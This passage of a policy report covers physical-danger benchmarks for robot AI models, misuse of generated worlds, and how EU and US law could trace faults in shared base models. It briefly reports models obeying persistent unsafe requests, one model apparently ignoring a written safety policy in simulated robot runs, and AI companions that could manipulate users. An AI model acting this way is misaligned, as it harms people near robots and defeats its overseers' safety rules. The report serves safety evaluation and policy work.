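Some direct evidence suggests that looking further ahead helps. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) compares guardrails for AI agents in a text-based driving test. A short-sighted guardrail failed 55.6 per cent of the time. One trained on the long-term consequences of actions did much better, but still failed 18.8 per cent of the time.

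Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test whether AI models understand physical danger. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the first version, along with written rules for robots called constitutions. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced the second, based on injury reports from American hospitals and safety rules for robots.

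In one of the 319 written scenarios, a three-year-old has a pill in his mouth from a grandmother's pill case. The model has to identify the most likely injury and its severity, then assess how a proposed action would change the risk.

| Task | Result, September 2025 |
|---|---|
| Name the likeliest injury | 92.3% on average for three leading models |
| Judge whether the injury would be severe | 88.7% on average for the same models |
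| Judge how an action affects the risk | 74% for the top models |
| Judge the severity of injury after the action | 66% for the top models |
| Obey the robot's physical limits when choosing objects in a picture | Broken in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

The 74 and 66 per cent figures matter most for the hopeful view, because a guardrail has to predict what an action will do. Knowing that hot water burns is less useful to a robot that can't tell whether adding cold water for ten seconds will make the bath safe.

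Models were also worse at recognising danger in video than in text. GPT-5 scored 40 points lower on video, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 27 points lower. Smaller models, which are fast enough to run on a robot, generally did worse than large ones. All the models did better with more time to reason, and models trained on worked examples of safety reasoning obeyed physical limits better than any of the leading models.

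These results are more than a year old, and newer models are probably better. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced a third benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a model refuses unsafe commands, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when it is unsure. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that its new reasoning model stopped a humanoid robot when a person came near and let it resume work only once the area was clear.

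Google DeepMind doesn't yet trust these abilities in a care home. Its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work, including healthcare. The company also says the feature that stops its robots near people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

Refusing harmful requests is a separate skill from foreseeing accidents. *Inspect Robots* (2026) tested six general-purpose models on four unsafe instructions. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash refused to mutilate a human-shaped object in most trials. This is encouraging, but a robot running one of these models may still obey a user who keeps asking.

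In November 2026, *LEASH* reported tests of a safety system for robots controlled by general-purpose models. Four models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, caused no observed harm in 13 runs each on a physical robot. With so few runs, the true rate of harm for each could still be as high as about 21 per cent. Grok 4.7 caused harm in five of its 13 runs, hitting the table and the robot's wrist camera. In some simulated runs, Gemini 4 Argon seemed to ignore the written safety policy, so a model given the right rule may still not follow it.

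### Misusing a realistic world

*When AI & Human Worlds Collide*, by Ben Bariach, an Oxford researcher who has also worked on AI governance inside leading AI companies, describes how people could misuse generated worlds. Bariach worries that augmented-reality systems could guide people through dangerous acts well before robots are skilled enough to carry them out. Agents could also practise in simulation to learn dangerous physical knowledge, such as how projectiles behave in wind.

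Genie 4 is a poor place to practise a real attack because its sessions are short, its versions of real places are inaccurate, and it makes mistakes in physics. These limits will offer less protection as the models improve.

Bariach's other concerns don't depend on accurate physics, so they may become serious sooner. A model that predicts how people react to a tone of voice or a facial expression could make an AI companion more persuasive and help it manipulate its user. Glasses and other wearables that rely on world models could also record people's homes and movements in great detail.

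Bariach still thinks the benefits may far outweigh the risks, and suggests that developers decide early what kinds of knowledge their models should have. That choice is difficult. For example, if a developer removes injury footage so that nobody can use the model to plan injuries, a care robot built on that model may not be able to predict that a hot bath will burn someone.

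## Who should check a model that is used in many industries?

If a care robot scalds a resident, the fault may lie in the base model, in the copy a robotics company made from it, or in how the care home runs the robot. Regulators should judge the robot itself, because that is what can hurt people. But they also need to find every machine that might share a fault in a base model, and current law does little to help them do this.

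### Who knows what, and who pays

NVIDIA knows more than anyone about how it trained Cosmos 3. The model card lists 393 dataset entries, including 340 million samples of YouTube video and 7 million private first-person recordings. But NVIDIA can't know what everyone who downloads the model will build with it.

A company that specialises the model knows which recordings it added and how its robot performed. NVIDIA specialised the model itself for the DROID policy. *Cosmos 3* reports that NVIDIA started from 350 hours of robot data and filtered out the failed demonstrations. If the arm later reacted badly to a slipping cup, an investigator would want to know that those demonstrations had been removed.

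| Company | What it knows | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Base-model developer | Training data and known weaknesses | Which machines run copies of the model |
| Company that specialises the model | The data it added and its robot's test results | Exactly what the base model learned from |
| Operator | The site, the accidents and the near misses | Which base model the robot uses |

NVIDIA tells users that they are responsible for integrating the model safely and adding guardrails before deployment. In the model card, it also calls for more testing with data from the intended use. This is sound engineering advice, since NVIDIA can't test a bath robot it has never seen. But it makes the robot maker responsible for a base model it didn't train.

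NVIDIA's terms also don't bind the resident, who never agreed to them. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Under the directive, an injured person can claim against the robot's manufacturer and sometimes against the maker of a faulty component. It exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and a court might have to decide whether a chipmaker's free model qualifies. The resident would probably sue the robot maker, which would then have to work out whether the base model was to blame.

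### Rules for machines and rules for models

Sector rules apply to the finished product. In the EU, a new type of car needs approval before it goes on sale. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and states such as California issue permits for driverless cars. Industrial robots come under machinery law in the EU and workplace safety law in the United States, and engineers in both places use standards such as ISO 10218.

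These rules can work without anyone understanding the neural network. An inspector can measure a car's stopping distance regardless of which software controls the brakes. The rules work less well for a world model that a company uses only to test its robot. That model never becomes part of the product, so a regulator may see only the test results and miss situations that the simulator leaves out or gets wrong.

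Rules for general-purpose AI apply to the base model, whatever people build with it. The United States has no general federal law of this kind. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, far more than Cosmos 3 needed. The EU's AI Act also covers much smaller models.

### Is a world model "general-purpose"?

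The AI Act's definition requires "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a more practical test. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), or single calculations, and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video.

The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce that risk, test the model against attacks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

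A common rule of thumb for the computation used in training is

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters trained × tokens

NVIDIA trained Cosmos 3 Super's 32-billion-parameter generator on 19.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting attention across long videos could raise this estimate to about 6 × 10²⁴. Super can generate text, images and video, so it almost certainly counts as general-purpose, but on these figures it is below the systemic-risk threshold.

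However, NVIDIA built Super from an Alibaba model. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 language models on about 36 trillion tokens, which for a model with 32 billion parameters adds roughly 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and brings the total above 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act counts cumulative computation, so Super's legal status may depend on whether the Commission includes another company's earlier training.

The answer matters because Cosmos 3 has an open licence. The developer of a free, open-source model may not have to provide documentation to the authorities or to companies that build on it, though it must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. NVIDIA has published a lot about Cosmos 3 anyway, but another developer might not.

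Whether a model counts as general-purpose also depends on what it produces. Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider?* (2025), a law firm's guide, repeats the Commission's example of a weather model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, which isn't general-purpose if it can't generate text, speech, images or video. By the same reasoning, a JEPA that plans a robot's movements without generating pictures could fall outside the rules, while a generator of fantasy landscapes falls inside them. Output type is a poor way to sort models by physical danger, though the Commission's guidelines aren't binding and allow exceptions.

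Companies that specialise a model rarely take on its developer's duties. Under the guidelines, they do so only if the extra training uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. NVIDIA's image-to-video version of Super needed about 50 billion tokens of extra training, or roughly 0.25 per cent of the number in the original training. A robot maker could change how the model behaves around people and stay far below the limit, though sector rules would still apply to its robot.

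The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. So far its AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. The 10²⁵ threshold may also need to change. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months.

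### A gap for cars and factory robots

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act in July 2026 and delayed its rules for high-risk systems.

| Rules | Date |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models released since 2 August 2025 | Already apply |
| General-purpose models released before then | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk uses that the Act lists itself, including some biometric systems | 2 December 2027 |
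| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| New AI requirements in machinery law | By 2 August 2028 |

The amendments also moved machinery into the group of products, including cars, that sector law governs almost entirely. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that machinery law is now the main framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. The change spares robot manufacturers two overlapping sets of rules but removes a useful protection.

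Under the amended Article 25 of the AI Act, a company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must agree in writing on what information, technical access and help it will provide, even if the model is an open general-purpose one. If someone turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, the original supplier normally has to disclose the system's known failure modes and give access for testing. A robot maker needs this kind of help from the developer of its base model.

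But Article 25 doesn't apply to high-risk AI in cars or machinery. The Commission must add AI requirements to machinery law, and the amendments list the articles those requirements must reflect. These include the articles on risk management, data quality, monitoring after sale and incident reports, but not Article 25.

From August 2028, the maker of a surgical robot could therefore be legally entitled to information about the robot's base model, while the maker of a factory robot using the same model might not be. If the model is open and below the systemic-risk threshold, its developer may not owe the factory robot's maker any documentation under the general-purpose rules either. There is no good safety reason for this difference.

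Supervision is also divided between the AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, and other authorities, which oversee cars and machines, even when one company makes both the model and the machine. Someone has to connect a complaint about a robot in one country with a complaint about a car in another.

### California acts on behaviour

A sector regulator can act quickly without knowing what caused a problem. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Three had entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another had apparently tried to get past highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic.

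Similar incidents had happened in May, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). The DMV had already imposed restrictions, and Waymo had recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis in June to keep them out of highway construction zones. When the problem came back, the DMV called it an "imminent hazard to public safety". MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the DMV restricted Waymo's permits for deployment and driverless testing. These restrictions will stay until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem.

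No source ties these incidents to the Waymo World Model. The DMV could act on the cars' behaviour without deciding whether the simulator, the driving software or something else had caused it.

Waymo said the incidents near the Highway 101 construction site involved no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Its own safety analyses have also found that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would over the same distance. The DMV was still right to step in, because a low average crash rate doesn't protect a road worker from a car that drives into a closed work zone.

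The order applied only to Waymo and only in California, but Waymo then chose to pause its freeway driving elsewhere too. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas where Waymo's cars had been using freeways: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

Waymo could do this easily because it controls its own driving software. If ten companies had built on a base model that couldn't recognise closed lanes, stopping one would have left the other nine on the road. The DMV would also have needed a list of those companies, and no such public list exists.

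### What the Takata recalls can teach

Regulators have traced a dangerous shared part before. The Japanese supplier Takata made airbag inflators whose propellant could deteriorate in heat and humidity. Some exploded in crashes and threw metal fragments at the people in the car. The American recalls covered about 67 million inflators in vehicles from 19 carmakers.

Paper records made this possible. Takata identified the defective types of inflator, carmakers matched them to vehicle identification numbers, and registration records identified the owners. The regulator could then send scarce replacement parts first to the cars at greatest risk, such as older ones in hot, humid places. The process was still slow. The first recall came in 2008, but Takata didn't accept that the defect was nationwide until 2015.

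Copies of a model are much harder to track. Cosmos 3's licence requires people to keep its legal notices, according to eWeek's *Nvidia Cosmos 3 Brings Open Weights to Robotics*, but a regulator can't tell from a notice in a software folder which robots use the model. A hash, a short code calculated from a file, can identify an exact checkpoint. But fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore the hash, so a regulator can't use the new hash to identify the original model.

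Each specialised copy would therefore need a record of its base checkpoint and the serial numbers of the machines that run it. The record should also name any world model used to test the copy or generate its training data, because faults can spread through testing and training data too.

A regulator could use these records to decide where to look, but not to determine which machines are faulty. Retraining may have removed the fault from one copy of the model and left it in another, so each manufacturer would have to test its own copy.

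Software security already has a common format for the answers. NVIDIA publishes Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) documents for some known flaws in the open-source software packaged with Cosmos 3. A VEX document can mark a product as affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation. Robot makers could respond to a warning about a base model in the same way.

### Which proposals are worth the cost?

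A register of the models built on each base model would do the most to close the tracing gap. Manufacturers should have to register the models in their machines, because the developer of an open model can't know who has downloaded it. The regulator could keep the entries confidential to protect trade secrets, and could limit the register to machines that can seriously injure people.

Checking would be easiest to start now, while there are few humanoid robots. Rachman and colleagues cite a projection that about 82,000 will ship in 2026, up from roughly 2,500 in 2024.

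Shared incident reports would make the register far more useful. If a car and a warehouse robot both fail to notice a temporary barrier, a regulator could check whether they share a base model. The reports should include near misses. Federal reporting rules for automated driving in the United States focus on crashes, so a car that enters a construction zone and hits nothing might go unreported. Companies may hide near misses if they fear lawsuits or bad publicity, but aviation has dealt with this problem for decades by letting pilots report problems in confidence.

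Notice and retesting matter most for models that the supplier runs itself, because an update can change every customer's system at once. The supplier should announce the update and keep the old version available while customers test the new one. A downloaded copy doesn't change until its owner replaces it, so warning the owner when somebody finds a fault is more urgent.

Requiring full retesting after every update would be a mistake, because it would discourage repairs. The AI Act already creates a small incentive against them. A medical robot that is on the market before August 2028 can stay outside the new high-risk rules unless its design changes significantly, so its manufacturer might keep a faulty base model to avoid those rules. A better rule would be to test each update on a fixed set of dangerous scenes and require more tests only if the results change.

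Independent test sets would be especially useful for checking simulators. NVIDIA's model card cites standard public benchmarks, which any developer can study and train for. An independent laboratory could instead keep a private set of records of real collisions and near misses and check whether a world model predicts them. This couldn't establish how often a rare failure happens, but it could expose a model that shows every dangerous swerve ending safely. The laboratory would have to keep adding cases as developers learned what was in the old ones.

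A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a machine is safe enough for a particular job. Its main benefit is that the manufacturer has to state its assumptions. In a good one for the bath robot, the manufacturer would explain how the robot measures the water temperature, what happens if the thermometer fails, and whether the robot and its simulator come from the same base model. But a company can write a persuasive safety case based on poor tests, and a regulator with few AI specialists may not notice. Safety cases are therefore much more useful alongside independent tests than as a substitute for them.

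### The burden on games

Developers can reasonably object that rules for base models would burden harmless uses. Nobody gets hurt when a castle wall disappears in Genie 4, so it would be unreasonable to make Google prove that the model can safely test a robot before letting people explore a virtual castle.

This is a strong argument against requiring safety approval for every base model, but a much weaker one against asking developers to track versions and disclose known faults. Doing so takes little effort and also helps game studios.

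The amended AI Act contains a sensible compromise, at least for the products that Article 25 covers. A supplier that has clearly ruled out turning its AI system into a high-risk one doesn't have to help somebody who does it anyway. Google could reasonably rule this out for a system meant for games, but NVIDIA couldn't do so convincingly for Cosmos 3, which it promotes for robots, self-driving cars and factories. Regulators should consider a company's marketing as well as its disclaimers. Otherwise, suppliers could market their models to robot makers while refusing to answer their questions.

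Thresholds based on computing power handle this problem badly, because they can put extra duties on a large model that only generates games while missing a small one that controls a robot arm strong enough to crush someone's hand.
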